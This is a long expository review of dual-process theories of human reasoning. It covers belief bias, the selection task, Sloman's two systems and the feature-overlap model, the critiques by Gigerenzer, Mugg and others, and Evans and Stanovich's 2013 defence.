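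Believability and validity interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. As in the first experiment, believability mattered more for invalid arguments, with a difference of 61 percentage points on the averages against 33 for valid ones. Put the other way round, validity made a difference of 46 points for unbelievable conclusions but only 18 for believable ones. The interaction was statistically significant in the first two experiments and just short of significance in the third. Evans and colleagues considered three explanations:

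- **Selective scrutiny.** People accept a conclusion they believe without checking it, and examine the logic only when they disbelieve it.
- **Misinterpreted necessity.** The invalid conclusions in these experiments do not contradict the premises. They could be true, but they need not be. People who don't grasp that a valid conclusion has to follow necessarily may feel free to go by belief in such cases.
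- **Uneven materials.** The believable conclusions had ratings close to the top of the believability scale, but the unbelievable ones were only about a point below its middle. Belief may have pulled harder towards "yes" than disbelief pulled towards "no".

To choose between them, Evans and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud and sorted the recordings by what came up first. Some people mentioned only the conclusion, some began with the conclusion and went on to the premises, and about a quarter worked from the premises to the conclusion. The table gives the percentage who answered in line with belief on the two kinds of problem where belief gave the wrong answer:

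| What people mentioned | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion only | 70% | 73% |
| Conclusion, then premises | 48% | 78% |
| Premises, then conclusion | 30% | 54% |

The recordings fit selective scrutiny poorly. If people checked the premises mainly when they disbelieved the conclusion, far fewer should have mentioned only the conclusion when it was unbelievable, but the share fell only from 43% for believable conclusions to 38% for unbelievable ones. Among people who did consult the premises, belief also had a stronger effect on invalid problems than on valid ones, which selective scrutiny does not explain. The recordings could not distinguish between misinterpreted necessity and uneven materials. The interaction was weakest in the third experiment, which stressed necessity most, and Evans and colleagues thought this might favour misinterpreted necessity.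 In 1992, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues still listed selective scrutiny as one of the two main explanations, alongside misinterpreted necessity, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*.

The recordings also softened Wason and Evans's 1975 conclusion. People who worked from the premises made fewer belief-biased errors, so what they said partly reflected how they had reasoned. Those who mentioned only the conclusion often justified their answer with irrelevant facts, which was closer to what Wason and Evans would have expected. Logic had some influence even on this group, since they sided with belief more often when it agreed with logic. Evans and colleagues concluded that the recordings reflected both reasoning and rationalisation.

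Evans and colleagues also asked whether the averages might hide two kinds of people, those who follow logic and those who follow belief. In the third experiment, each person judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted the first, nine accepted the second. Of the 16 who rejected the first, eight accepted the second. A person's answer to one problem therefore barely predicted their answer to the other, and Evans and colleagues took this as evidence that logic and belief compete within each person. The evidence is weak because the experiment had only 32 people, and a single process with variable results would also fit it.

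In this competition, logic and belief both influence the answer, and one prevails. In the heuristic-analytic theory of 1984, they work in sequence. The heuristic stage selects information, and the analytic stage then determines the answer. Competition is the easier way to describe a person who understands an argument but still accepts its conclusion because it is believable. Under the 1984 theory, that person would have reasoned from poorly selected information.

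### What the theory predicts in advance

The theory's main weakness is the phrase "seems relevant". If the only sign that a card seemed relevant is that people chose it, then explaining the choice by its relevance is circular. Evans identified matching bias before he worked out the heuristics behind it, so the theory did not predict the original results.

Eye movements offer an independent measure. If heuristic processes pick the cards and analytic thinking only supplies reasons, people should look longer at the cards they choose than at those they reject. Lucas tested this in a series of eye-tracking experiments reported in *Relevance and rationalisation in the Wason selection task*. The difference was reliable but always small, even when the rule and the cards appeared separately so that reading the rule could not obscure it.

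Evans and Linden Ball later found evidence against the strongest version of the theory. In *Do people reason on the Wason selection task?* (2010), they reanalysed data from an earlier eye-tracking study. People looked at the matching cards for roughly the same time, whatever the cards' logical role, but chose some much more often than others. A card can thus attract attention and still be rejected, so reasoning must sometimes affect the choice as well as justify it. Evans had already revised the theory in 2006 to give analytic thinking more scope to intervene.

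Realistic versions of the task are harder for the theory to predict. Wason and Shapiro replaced the letters and numbers with journeys, using the rule "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by car". Ten of 16 students solved this version, compared with two of 16 for the abstract one. Other researchers, including Evans, could not replicate the result. According to Lucas, Griggs and Cox suggested in 1982 that realistic content helps only when it reminds people of a rule they know from experience. They predicted that students in Florida would do no better on the Manchester problem or one about Italian postage, but would do well when they imagined being police officers enforcing the local drinking age. All three predictions were correct, and about 75% solved the drinking problem.

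Most people also solved a problem about a department store in which receipts for large purchases needed a manager's signature. Few had ever checked such receipts, so memory could not fully explain their success. In both the drinking and receipt problems, the solver takes the rule as given and looks for people who break it, whereas in Wason's problem the solver tests whether the rule is true. Evans's theory can accommodate all these results by supposing that some content makes the right cards seem relevant, but it did not identify that content before the experiments.

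For belief bias, the idea of competing processes predicts that both logic and belief will affect the answers and that people will do worst when the two conflict. It does not predict the interaction between logic and belief, so Evans and colleagues needed three further explanations for it. It also does not predict any acceptance rate, so the 56% found for valid but unbelievable arguments supports it no better than 40% or 70% would have. Guyote and Sternberg's rival 1981 model of syllogisms made predictions that were easier to prove wrong. Evans and colleagues point out that its estimates implied people would reason more logically with believable material, and the experiments showed the opposite. Researchers have since fitted mathematical models to belief-bias rates, which requires stating each account of logic and belief in numerical terms.

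## Sloman's associative and rule-based systems, 1996

In Evans's 1984 theory, heuristic and analytic processes work one after the other, so each person ends up with one answer. Steven Sloman, a cognitive scientist at Brown University, proposed in 1996 that people have two reasoning systems that work on the same problem at the same time, each able to produce its own answer. The two answers should then sometimes contradict each other, and Sloman's main evidence for two systems is that people do feel such contradictions.

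### What each system does

Sloman's paper, *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning*, uses the example of working out change at a cash register. Sometimes the amount springs to mind, and sometimes the customer has to break up the sum and do the arithmetic learned at school. Sloman attributed the first kind of answer to an associative system and the second to a rule-based system.

The associative system relies on similarity and contiguity in time. It registers which things tend to go together and treats a new case like the old ones it resembles. People are aware of its answer but not of how they reached it.

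The rule-based system operates on symbols, and its rules contain variables, which are placeholders for anything of the right kind. The rule "if all birds have X, and this animal is a bird, then this animal has X" holds for robins, ostriches and undiscovered birds, regardless of how typical they are. The rule-based system can also combine symbols into an unlimited number of new thoughts, which the associative system cannot do. Rule-based reasoning usually goes one step at a time and needs working memory.

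Sloman thought the two systems complement each other. The associative system gives quick answers that are often good enough, and the rule-based system lets people explain why an answer is right, because it represents logical and causal relations. Mugg (2015), in *How Many Minds Do We Need?*, lists several other contrasts that Sloman did not intend. Both systems can reason deductively and inductively. Both can also be rational, as when someone recognises food on a dinner table by intuition, and rule-based reasoning can go wrong when a person deliberately applies the wrong rule. Awareness is only a rough guide to which system is at work. Mathematicians report that the answer to a hard problem can come to them while they are thinking about something else, and Sloman allowed that unconscious rule-based processing might have produced it.

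According to *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning*, the rule-based system can suppress an associative answer but cannot completely inhibit the associative system. A person can therefore give the answer that follows from a rule and still feel drawn to the associative one.

### Simultaneous contradictory belief

To show that there are two systems, Sloman looked for problems that meet what he called Criterion S. A problem meets it if it "causes people to simultaneously believe two contradictory responses". He reasoned that one system working on one problem gives one answer at a time, so a person who holds two contradictory answers must have used two systems. Wrong answers alone aren't enough evidence, because a single system can make mistakes. He defined belief loosely, as "a propensity, feeling, or conviction that a response is appropriate", even if it is too weak to act on.

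Sloman's model for this experience was the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines are equally long, but one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has the arrowheads reversed, which makes it look longer. The lines still look unequal to people who have measured them and know they are equal. The Necker cube is a line drawing in which either of two faces can seem to be at the front. It creates no lasting conflict, because people see one version at a time and the two alternate. The conflict in the Müller-Lyer illusion is between seeing and knowing, so it cannot by itself show that there are two systems of reasoning, as Sloman later acknowledged.

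Sloman found the Linda problem similar to the Müller-Lyer illusion. He accepted the proof that a feminist bank teller cannot be more probable than a bank teller, but still sensed that the description he could imagine more easily was more likely to be true. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould described the same feeling, writing that "a little homunculus in my head continues to jump up and down", insisting that Linda can't just be a bank teller. Sloman asked five colleagues whether the Linda problem was more like the Müller-Lyer illusion or the Necker cube, and all five chose the Müller-Lyer illusion.

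A problem about birds produces a similar conflict. Daniel Osherson and colleagues asked people in 1990 which of these arguments was stronger:

- Robins have an ulnar artery. Therefore, birds have an ulnar artery.
- Robins have an ulnar artery. Therefore, ostriches have an ulnar artery.

Most people chose the argument about birds in general. But if all birds have the artery, then ostriches have it, so the conclusion about birds cannot be more probable than the conclusion about ostriches. This error, called the inclusion fallacy, violates the conjunction rule, since a claim about all birds is a claim about ostriches together with claims about every other kind of bird. Sloman thought the proof did not remove the intuition, because a fact about robins still seems poor evidence about an animal as different as an ostrich.

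In an experiment published in 1998, Sloman told people that every piece of electronic equipment exhibits "magnetic picofluctuation", a property he had made up. He then asked how probable it was that every piece of audio equipment exhibits it, and the average answer was 0.89. For kitchen appliances, which are less typical of electronic equipment, the average was 0.76 among people who had agreed that kitchen appliances are electronic. Anyone certain that they are should have answered 1. When questioned later, people conceded that 1 was a reasonable answer, but they thought their own lower answers were sensible too and could not explain why.

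People make a similar mistake without reasoning from any premise. Hampton's *The inverse conjunction fallacy* describes experiments in which people often believed a claim about all sofas but not the same claim about all uncomfortable handmade sofas. When they accepted both claims, they tended to be more confident of the general one.

### Connectionism and the feature-overlap model

Sloman's distinction came out of a dispute over how to model the mind. Connectionist models are networks of simple units that pass activity to one another in parallel along links of different strengths, somewhat as nerve cells do. Rival models store symbols in sentence-like structures and process them in sequence, as a computer program does. Sloman argued that people need something like both. Symbol systems seem better at handling variables, and networks at taking in many pieces of information at once and adjusting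 to context.

Two connectionist researchers had already made this kind of distinction. In 1988 Paul Smolensky distinguished an intuitive processor from a conscious rule interpreter. The links in the intuitive processor are soft constraints. Each favours some patterns of activity over others, but the other links can outweigh it, and the network ends up in the pattern that fits all of them best. A rule of logic is a hard constraint, which allows no exceptions. In 1990 Geoffrey Hinton based his distinction on how many times a network settles. When a network receives a problem, its activity changes until it settles into a stable pattern. For Hinton, an intuitive inference needs one such settling, while a rational inference needs several in a row, with the variables standing for different things each time.

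Sloman had also built a network of his own for arguments like the ones about ulnar arteries. He first presented it in 1991 and published a full account in 1993 under the title "Feature-based induction". Sloman and Wisniewski (1992), in *Extending the Domain of a Feature-based Model of Property Induction*, explain how it works:

1. The model represents each category as a list of features, with a number for each feature. In the simplest case the number is 1 if the category has the feature and 0 if it does not.
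2. The network has one input unit for each feature and a single output unit for the unfamiliar property, X. At first the links between them have no strength.
3. Each premise strengthens the links from its category's features to X. If a link has strength *w*, the premise category has the value *f* for that feature, and the category already activates X to the degree *a*, then the link's new strength is *w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*)*f*.
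4. The network then receives the features of the conclusion category, C. The strength of the argument is the activation of X that results.

The formula for the activation is:

strength = W · F(C) / |F(C)|²

W is the list of link strengths and F(C) is the list of C's feature values. The numerator is the sum of the link strengths, each multiplied by the matching feature value. The denominator is the sum of the squares of C's feature values. When all the features are 0 or 1 and there is only one premise, the formula gives the proportion of C's features that the premise category shares.

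Here is an example with three made-up feature lists:

| Feature | Robins | Birds in general | Ostriches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has feathers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lays eggs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sings | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lives in groups | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Runs fast | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Robins share three of the four features of birds in general, so the argument from robins to birds has a strength of 0.75. They share two of the ostrich's four features, so the argument from robins to ostriches has a strength of 0.5. The model thus commits the inclusion fallacy. *A Relevance Theory of Induction* points out that the model does not distinguish between levels of category, so it does not represent the fact that ostriches are birds.

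If we add the premise that ostriches have X, the links from "lives in groups" and "runs fast" each rise from 0 to 0.5, and the strength of the conclusion about birds rises from 0.75 to 0.875. A second premise about a bird with the same features as a robin would add nothing, because the robin premise already activates X fully for those features. People likewise tend to find an argument stronger when its premises concern dissimilar animals.

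The model also explains why reversing an argument can change its strength. People often judge "tigers have X, therefore buffaloes have X" to be stronger than the reverse. The shared features are the same in both directions, but people's feature ratings add up to a smaller total for buffaloes than for tigers. If tigers had ten features, buffaloes had six and they shared four, the argument from tigers to buffaloes would have a strength of 4/6, or 0.67, and the reverse would have 4/10, or 0.40.

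Sloman and Wisniewski report that the model accounted for 11 of 12 known patterns in such judgements. With the feature ratings for mammals and one adjustable number, the model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.96, 0.97, 0.59, 0.83 and 0.77 in five sets of data. The model failed on the pattern in which an extra premise weakens an argument. Psychology students, on average, found "flies have X, therefore bees have X" stronger than the same argument with the added premise that aardvarks have X. In the model, a premise can strengthen a link or leave it unchanged but never weaken it. Sloman and Wisniewski suggested that letting the links fade as new premises come in would solve this.

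Because the model ignores what the property X is, Sloman first applied it only to properties that people knew nothing about. He and Wisniewski then tested familiar properties on 48 students, who rated arguments such as "collies hate salted peanuts, therefore Siamese cats hate salted peanuts" and tried to explain each statement. Similarity between the animals influenced the ratings even when the students could explain the statements. It predicted the strength of an argument about equally well whether they could (a correlation of 0.40) or could not (0.43).

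The feature-overlap model gives exact predictions for one kind of associative inference. Sloman had no comparable model of the rule-based system or of how strongly it suppresses an associative answer, so his theory as a whole doesn't predict how many people will commit the inclusion fallacy. He acknowledged that nobody had built a psychologically plausible device that combined networks with rules.

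### Gigerenzer and Regier's reply

In *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, published alongside Sloman's paper, Gigerenzer and Regier (1996) found his case appealing but his distinction blurred. They recalled the cognitive scientist Allen Newell's 1973 complaint that psychologists were explaining behaviour by one pair of opposites after another, which only made matters muddier. Sloman had likened his two systems to distinctions drawn by Smolensky, Hinton and Evans, to automatic and controlled processing, and to Freud's primary and secondary processes. Gigerenzer and Regier objected that these distinctions do not divide the mind in the same way.

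Their clearest example is the Bayesian network, a diagram of propositions in which each link carries a probability. The network combines many soft constraints into the most consistent overall state, which makes it associative by Smolensky's standard. But its links connect propositions expressed in symbols, and it explicitly follows the rules of probability, which makes it rule-based. Sloman therefore has to define his systems either by soft and hard constraints or by whether they follow rules.

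Hinton's distinction fits the Linda problem poorly. Sloman describes the rule-based system as sequential and attributes the correct answer to it, but that answer takes only one application of one rule. Representativeness is also hard to classify. Sloman treats it as associative, but a mathematician can write it as a likelihood, the probability that a bank teller would fit Linda's description. If a person explicitly calculated that probability, the judgement would both rest on similarity and follow a rule. Sloman conceded that rules are powerful enough to describe any apparently associative process.

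Gigerenzer and Regier suggested that Sloman could avoid the problem by defining an inference as associative if and only if feature overlap or contiguity in time can account for it. The definition is clear, and Sloman's model of induction already measures feature overlap. But to adopt it, he would have had to give up the parallels with Smolensky and Hinton. He would also have had to give up his claim that the associative system predicts roughly as well as a sophisticated statistician, since statistics covers far more than similarity and contiguity.

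They also argued that people may feel torn between two answers for reasons that have nothing to do with two systems. One reason is ambiguous wording. Gigerenzer and Regier collected estimates from several studies of how people interpret the Linda problem:

| Interpretation | Share of people |
|---|---|
| "Bank teller" means a bank teller who is not a feminist | 30–40% |
| "Bank teller and feminist" means "feminist, if she is a bank teller" | 18% |
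| An ordinary problem in probability | 10–20% |

Under either of the first two interpretations, ranking the feminist bank teller higher is not a mistake. If "bank teller" excludes feminists, neither category contains the other. If the question is how likely Linda is to be a feminist given that she is a bank teller, the conjunction rule does not apply. Someone who later learns the intended meaning may feel that both answers are right, because each is right under one interpretation.

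Gigerenzer and Regier admitted that one study had looked for an effect of ambiguity and found none. Other results suggest that ambiguity explains part of the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman's "whether or not" wording cut the fallacy by 28 percentage points, close to the 30–40% of people who may assume that Linda isn't a feminist. More than half still chose the conjunction. In Chandrashekar and colleagues' experiment, the separate groups had no contrast to suggest "not a feminist", but their estimates for Linda still broke the conjunction rule.

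People can also feel torn because two sound standards of reasoning disagree. In the selection task, propositional logic favours A and 7, but statistical theories can favour other choices, including ones that psychologists had attributed to association. Someone who finds both answers convincing may be torn between two sets of rules.

Cevolani, Coraci and De Benedetto (2025), in *Truthlikeness and the inclusion fallacy*, make a similar case for the arguments about birds. They suggest that people may aim for the conclusion closest to the whole truth instead of the most probable one. "Robins fly and have an orange-red chest" is less probable than "robins fly", but it is more informative and, because it is true, closer to the whole truth. In the same way, a conclusion about all birds may be a better guess than a conclusion about one species. They quote William James's two commandments, to know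 the truth and to avoid error, and note that a person who cared only about avoiding error would believe nothing but tautologies. Preferring the broader conclusion is defensible by this standard, but it would take further evidence to show that people who prefer it are aiming for the whole truth.

The third reason is unstated assumptions, which Gigerenzer and Regier illustrate with the three-doors problem. A game-show host hides a prize behind one of three doors. A contestant picks door A, and the host opens door C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door B. If the host knows where the prize is and always opens a losing door that the contestant did not pick, switching wins two times in three. If he opened one of the other two doors at random and happened to reveal a goat, switching makes no difference. People feel drawn to both answers because the problem as usually told does not specify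 how the host chooses a door, and this explanation does not require two reasoning systems.

Sloman replied that he and the same five colleagues thought the three-doors problem was like the Necker cube, with the two answers alternating, so it doesn't meet Criterion S. His case then depends on people being able to tell by introspection whether they hold two beliefs at once or switch between them.

### Whether the beliefs are simultaneous

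In *Simultaneous Contradictory Belief and the Two-Systems Hypothesis*, the philosopher Joshua Mugg (2013) accepts that simultaneous contradictory beliefs would be strong evidence for more than one reasoning system, but argues that Sloman's examples do not show that the contradictory beliefs are simultaneous. A person may first think that the argument about birds is stronger, then hear that ostriches are birds and change their mind. In one experiment that Sloman cites, 83% of people chose the correct conclusion to a syllogism when it was believable, and 67% did so when the premises led them towards a different conclusion that they already believed. More people made mistakes on the second syllogism, but this does not show that anybody believed both conclusions at once.

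Mugg explains the picofluctuation results by proposing that people were not quite sure that every kitchen appliance is electronic, since a hand-cranked egg beater might count as a kitchen appliance. In this account, people took the missing premise for granted after the experimenters pointed out the error, and agreed that the answer should be 1, but their earlier answer had also been reasonable. This explanation is less convincing for the people who had already agreed that kitchen appliances are electronic, although they may have agreed without being certain.

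That leaves the reports of Sloman, Gould and the five colleagues. Mugg gives them little weight, since all of them knew the problem and the theories about it. He proposes a test on people who do not:

1. Give people the Linda problem and keep those who get it wrong.
2. Explain the conjunction fallacy to half of them. Explain an unrelated puzzle, such as the three-doors problem, to the other half, taking care that it demands as much mental effort.
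3. Give everyone a Stroop test, in which they name the colour of the ink while reading words that spell out other colours. People do worse on it when their mental resources are depleted.

If the people who now accept the conjunction rule are still suppressing their first answer, they should do worse on the Stroop test than the others. The design would need another control, because just learning that they made a mistake might distract people.

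In his 2015 dissertation, Mugg tightened Sloman's criterion. Contradictory beliefs are not enough, because one reasoning system could store a belief that conflicts with what the person currently thinks. The contradiction must come from two reasoning processes that run at the same time. He also thought Sloman's definition of belief was too broad, since a person with a vague feeling that something is true does not necessarily believe it. The contrary intuition that remains after someone accepts the conjunction rule may be only such a feeling, and so may not count as a belief. Passing Mugg's test would show that there are at least two reasoning processes, but not that one is associative and the other follows rules. A failure would not prove that there is only one, since two systems might agree.

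### Sloman's later versions

Sloman (2002), in *Two Systems of Reasoning*, restated the argument from contradiction more vividly. He wrote that demonstrations like the Linda problem are gripping because readers make the mistakes themselves and feel a gap between their intuitions and the beliefs they consider rational. He described this as the appearance of "two minds at work".

By 2014 Sloman had changed his theory, as Mugg's dissertation describes. He now called the systems intuitive and deliberative, and rejected the labels "System 1" and "System 2" because they suggest that all theorists draw the same distinction. He still held that there is a single intuitive system, whereas Evans and Stanovich see many separate processes, and he required any system to be independent enough to be responsible for important parts of behaviour. He also accepted that deliberation often fails to suppress an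 intuition, particularly when deliberation does not lead to certainty and the intuition feels more right.

Sloman's largest change was to place causal structure in the intuitive system as well as the rule-based system, where he had put it in 1996. He compared "Steven admires Daniel because he is so candid" with "Steven annoys Daniel because he is so candid". English speakers know at once that "he" is Daniel in the first sentence and Steven in the second. The sentences have the same grammar, so readers must be using their knowledge of who causes admiration and who causes annoyance, and they do so without deliberating. This inference would probably not count as associative under Gigerenzer and Regier's proposed definition, since neither feature overlap nor contiguity in time seems to explain it.

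## Evans's revised theory and the dispute over two systems, 1999 to 2013

By the late 1990s, about a dozen theories split thinking in two, each with its own pair of terms. The psychologist Keith Stanovich introduced the labels "System 1" and "System 2", which Sloman came to reject, so that he could discuss these theories together without favouring one. The labels became famous, but by 2013 Stanovich had given them up, and he and Evans were defending a narrower theory against critics of dual-process theories in general.

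### Stanovich and West: one table and many test scores

Stanovich and his colleague Richard West arranged twelve theories in two columns. They put Sloman's associative system, Evans's heuristic processes and the "automatic" processes of research on attention under System 1, and the corresponding rule-based system, analytic processes and "controlled" processes under System 2. Below the theories they listed properties that the theorists had claimed for each side. System 1 was automatic, fast and undemanding, while System 2 was controlled, slow and demanding. They admitted that the theories differed in detail, but thought the family resemblance was clear.

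Stanovich and West thought the two systems mattered most for how people interpret a problem. With System 1, people treat a question as part of a conversation and bring in whatever they know about its subject. In the Linda problem, for example, they may suppose that the experimenter mentioned Linda's politics for a reason. System 2 lets them set all that aside and see two categories, one inside the other.

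Several critics had argued that the usual "wrong" answers were sensible answers to a question the experimenter had not meant to ask. To test this, Stanovich and West looked at who gave which answer. They borrowed Tversky and Paul Slovic's 1974 principle that a rule gains support if people accept it more readily the better they understand it. More able students should understand a problem better on average, so if they give the textbook answer more often, that answer is probably right.

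They usually measured ability with the SAT, the American university entrance test. Of 150 students who tried the Linda problem, 121 committed the conjunction fallacy, and their average score was 82 points below that of the 29 who avoided it. On syllogisms that set logic against belief, accuracy correlated with SAT scores at 0.47 in one experiment with about 180 students and at 0.41 in another with more than 500. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 across probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks. Even a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation between people, so many able people reason badly on these tasks.

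The selection task gave the most interesting result. Stanovich and West used a version about travel destinations, which most people fail, and the drinking-age and department-store versions, which most people solve:

| Version | Students correct | Their average SAT | Students incorrect | Their average SAT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel destinations | 17 | 1,270 | 197 | 1,187 | 83 |
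| Drinking age | 143 | 1,206 | 72 | 1,170 | 36 |
| Store receipts | 127 | 1,198 | 87 | 1,189 | 9 |

Stanovich and West proposed that ability makes a large difference only when the two systems lead to different answers. In the travel problem, System 1 leads students to the cards that the rule names, and they need System 2 to choose the right ones. In the receipts problem, both systems lead to the right cards, so weaker students do nearly as well as stronger ones.

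The principle that abler people's answers indicate the right one gave an awkward result in another problem. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. In a group of 1,000, the test would pick out one sick person and about 50 healthy people, so a person with a positive result has about a 2% chance of being ill. Students who put the chance above 90% had higher ability scores than those who put it below 10%. Stanovich and West took this as a possible sign that the textbook answer of 2% did not suit the problem, and philosophers had disputed the problem for years. They also suspected that the students who gave low answers had not used statistical reasoning, since those students tended to neglect statistics in other problems.

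Ability scores are better evidence about which answers take effort than about how many systems produce them. If everyone had a single reasoning process that worked better in some people than in others, people with higher scores would still do better on hard problems, and the gap would still shrink on easy ones.

### Kahneman's use of the labels

Daniel Kahneman, Tversky's collaborator, made the labels famous. In 2002 he and Shane Frederick used them to restate the older work on heuristics. In their account, System 1 quickly proposes an answer, and System 2 checks it, often carelessly, and may endorse, correct or replace it. Many proposals come from what they called attribute substitution, in which a person answers an easier question in place of a hard one. Judging Linda by resemblance is one example. The new account adds that the mistake survives because System 2 fails to correct it.

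The psychologist Magda Osman, in *A Case Study* (2013), traces much of the success of dual-process theories to Kahneman's Nobel lecture of 2002 and his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In the book, Kahneman described the two systems almost as characters with abilities and habits, but warned readers that they were fictions. Evans and Stanovich think that Kahneman, like Sloman, meant little more by "system" than a type of process, but many readers took the word more literally.

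### Evans's theory of 2006

In Evans's 1984 theory, analytic processes reasoned about whatever the heuristic processes had selected, so most mistakes began with a poor selection. In the version he published in 2006, analytic thinking can also go wrong by stopping too soon. The theory concerns hypothetical thinking, which means thinking about what might be true, or would be true if something else were. Evans assumed that people do this with mental models, each of which represents one possible state of affairs, and he proposed three principles:

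- Singularity: people consider only one model at a time.
- Relevance: they start with the model that seems most relevant, which is usually the most plausible one given what they know and what they are trying to do.
- Satisficing: they accept a model if it is good enough for the purpose, and drop it only if they find a reason to.

The economist Herbert Simon coined "satisficing" for settling on a good enough option instead of searching for the best. Put together, the principles describe a cycle:

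1. Heuristic processes supply a model, drawing on the wording of the problem, the person's background knowledge and the current goal.
2. The model suggests a default answer. If analytic thinking does not step in, the person gives that answer.
3. If analytic thinking does step in, the person checks the model. This is more likely when the person has time, has instructions to reason strictly, and is able and inclined to do so.
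4. If the model passes the check, the person answers from it. If it fails, the person builds another one and checks that.

Belief bias shows what this adds. On seeing a syllogism, people have a default answer from the conclusion alone, "yes" if they believe it and "no" if they don't. Those who go no further accept both believable conclusions and reject both unbelievable ones. Those who begin to reason look for a single model of the premises, and their beliefs influence which kind they look for. If they like the conclusion, they look for a model in which it is true. If they dislike it, they look for one in which it is false. Work by Evans and others published in 2000 and 2001 had already suggested this biased search. The four kinds of argument from the 1983 experiments then go as follows:

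| Argument | Default | What the reasoner looks for | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable (police dogs) | Yes | A model where the conclusion is true. Some highly trained dogs are vicious, and none of those is a police dog. | Yes |
| Valid, unbelievable (vitamin tablets) | No | A model where the conclusion is false. None exists, because the cheap tablets cannot be nutritional. | Yes |
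| Invalid, believable (cigarettes) | Yes | A model where the conclusion is true. Some cigarettes are cheap and harmless, and some expensive drug is addictive. | Yes (wrong) |
| Invalid, unbelievable (millionaires) | No | A model where the conclusion is false. Every millionaire is rich and idle, and the hard-working rich have less than a million. | No |

Reasoning changes the answer only for the vitamin tablets. For the cigarettes, the reasoner finds a model that fits the premises and the conclusion, and has no reason to look for one that refutes the argument, in which the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes. The singularity principle accounts for this error, because people consider one model at a time and proving that a conclusion doesn't follow takes a second model.

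This explains why belief has a stronger effect on invalid arguments, which needed a separate explanation in 1983. If a share *q* of people reason as in the table and the rest give the default, the group as a whole should accept the valid believable argument 100% of the time, the valid unbelievable one in a share *q* of cases, the invalid believable one 100% of the time and the invalid unbelievable one never. The acceptance rates in the first experiment were 92%, 46%, 92% and 8%. If *q* is about 45% and carelessness reverses 8% of all answers, the model reproduces all four figures.

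The later experiments fit the model less well. Averaged over all three experiments, people accepted 89% of the valid believable conclusions and 71% of the invalid believable ones, whereas the model predicts equal rates. Some people evidently looked for a counterexample to a conclusion they believed, and found it. Evans's principles allow for this, since satisficing is only a tendency, but they don't specify how often it should happen. To predict the 71%, the model would need another parameter estimated from the data.

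### Two designs: taking turns and running together

Evans called theories like his own "default-interventionist", a term he introduced in 2007. In these theories, an intuitive process produces a default answer, and slower reasoning may then intervene. He contrasted them with "parallel-competitive" theories, in which both processes start together and any conflict between their answers is resolved afterwards. Sloman's 1996 theory is parallel-competitive. Kahneman and Frederick's 2002 account is default-interventionist, as is the theory that Evans and Stanovich share.

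Evans and Stanovich had earlier held different views. In 1983 Evans and his colleagues described logic and belief as competing within each person, a view closer to Sloman's. When Stanovich and West published their table, they described System 2 as running in parallel with System 1 and overriding it in people with enough computing power.

Evans and Stanovich object to the idea that both processes run at once for two reasons. Intuition is usually much quicker than deliberation, so "the fast horse must wait for the slow horse" before a person can settle a conflict between them. Working memory is also too limited to use on every problem. They think people are "cognitive misers" who rely mostly on default answers and reason only when a combination of difficulty, novelty and motivation leads them to. They also reject Sloman's view that two processes can conflict only when a person holds two contradictory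 beliefs at once. On their account, many people who get the Linda problem wrong only ever had one answer in mind.

The objection about speed is weaker than it looks, because in a parallel design people could accept the intuitive answer whenever it arrives first and feels strong enough, before the slower process finishes. The objection about working memory is better, though it depends on the assumption that all rule-based reasoning needs working memory, which Sloman's theory also mostly makes.

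In the default-interventionist design, deliberation begins only when something is wrong with the default answer, so the theory must explain how the mind notices the problem before deliberating. Evans and Stanovich point to the "feeling of rightness" that Valerie Thompson has studied. When people feel sure of a first answer, they spend less time rethinking it and change it less often. But this also happens on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy, and on those tasks the feeling would not help people decide which answers to reconsider.

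### The critics: clusters, continua and rules

Evans criticized the two-system theory before most of his critics did. In 2006 he listed features that did not fit it. Some Type 1 processes depend on evolutionarily newer parts of the brain, conscious thought does not always control behavior, and a rule can be concrete and tied to its context. He concluded that a coherent theory of two systems was "far from evident". Evans (2008) tabulated the rival labels from several fields of psychology, assuming a generic theory, and then grouped the features, as he admitted, "somewhat arbitrarily".

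Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul criticized two-system theories in 2009 in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*. Theorists had defined the systems by pairs of opposite traits, and Keren and Schul doubted that the traits assigned to each system occurred together in practice. Counterexamples are easy to find. An adult asked to multiply seven by eight says "56" at once, without effort. That answer is fast and automatic, as System 1 answers should be, but it is also abstract, correct and learned at school, which are traits that theorists assigned to System 2. Keren and Schul also objected that the theories lacked conceptual clarity and rested on questionable methods.

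In 2011 the social psychologist Arie Kruglanski and Gigerenzer made the same complaint using numbers. Six either-or features allow 2⁶, or 64, combinations. If the features defined two systems, all processes should fall into just two of the 64.

Other critics argued that one process could explain the results. In 2004 Osman reviewed the evidence for two kinds of reasoning and found it "consistent with single-system accounts". She placed implicit, explicit and automatic reasoning along one continuum. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued that intuition and deliberation both follow rules and differ only in how hard the rules are to apply. On this view, a student who accepts the cigarette argument has followed an easy rule, such as accepting what one already believes, while a student who rejects it has followed a harder one. Belief bias would then be a conflict between rules, and inferring two processes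 from it would only redescribe the data.

### Evans and Stanovich's reply, 2013

Evans and Stanovich worked together for the first time on a 2013 paper answering these criticisms. Evans later said they had wanted to write "a strongly argued defence" that other researchers could use as a reference (*Paper to Advance Debate on Dual-Process Theories Genuinely Advanced Debate*, Social Science Space, 2024). It became the second most cited paper published that year in any journal from the academic publisher Sage.

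They conceded a good deal. The labels had multiplied confusingly, many of them were vague, and their own tables of features had encouraged people to expect all the features to occur together. They no longer defended two systems, only two types of process, and they cut the definitions down to very little:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Autonomous; does not need working memory | Needs working memory; allows cognitive decoupling and mental simulation |
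| Usual but not defining | Fast, unconscious, associative, tied to context, often biased, unrelated to ability | Slow, conscious, rule-based, abstract, often correct, related to ability |

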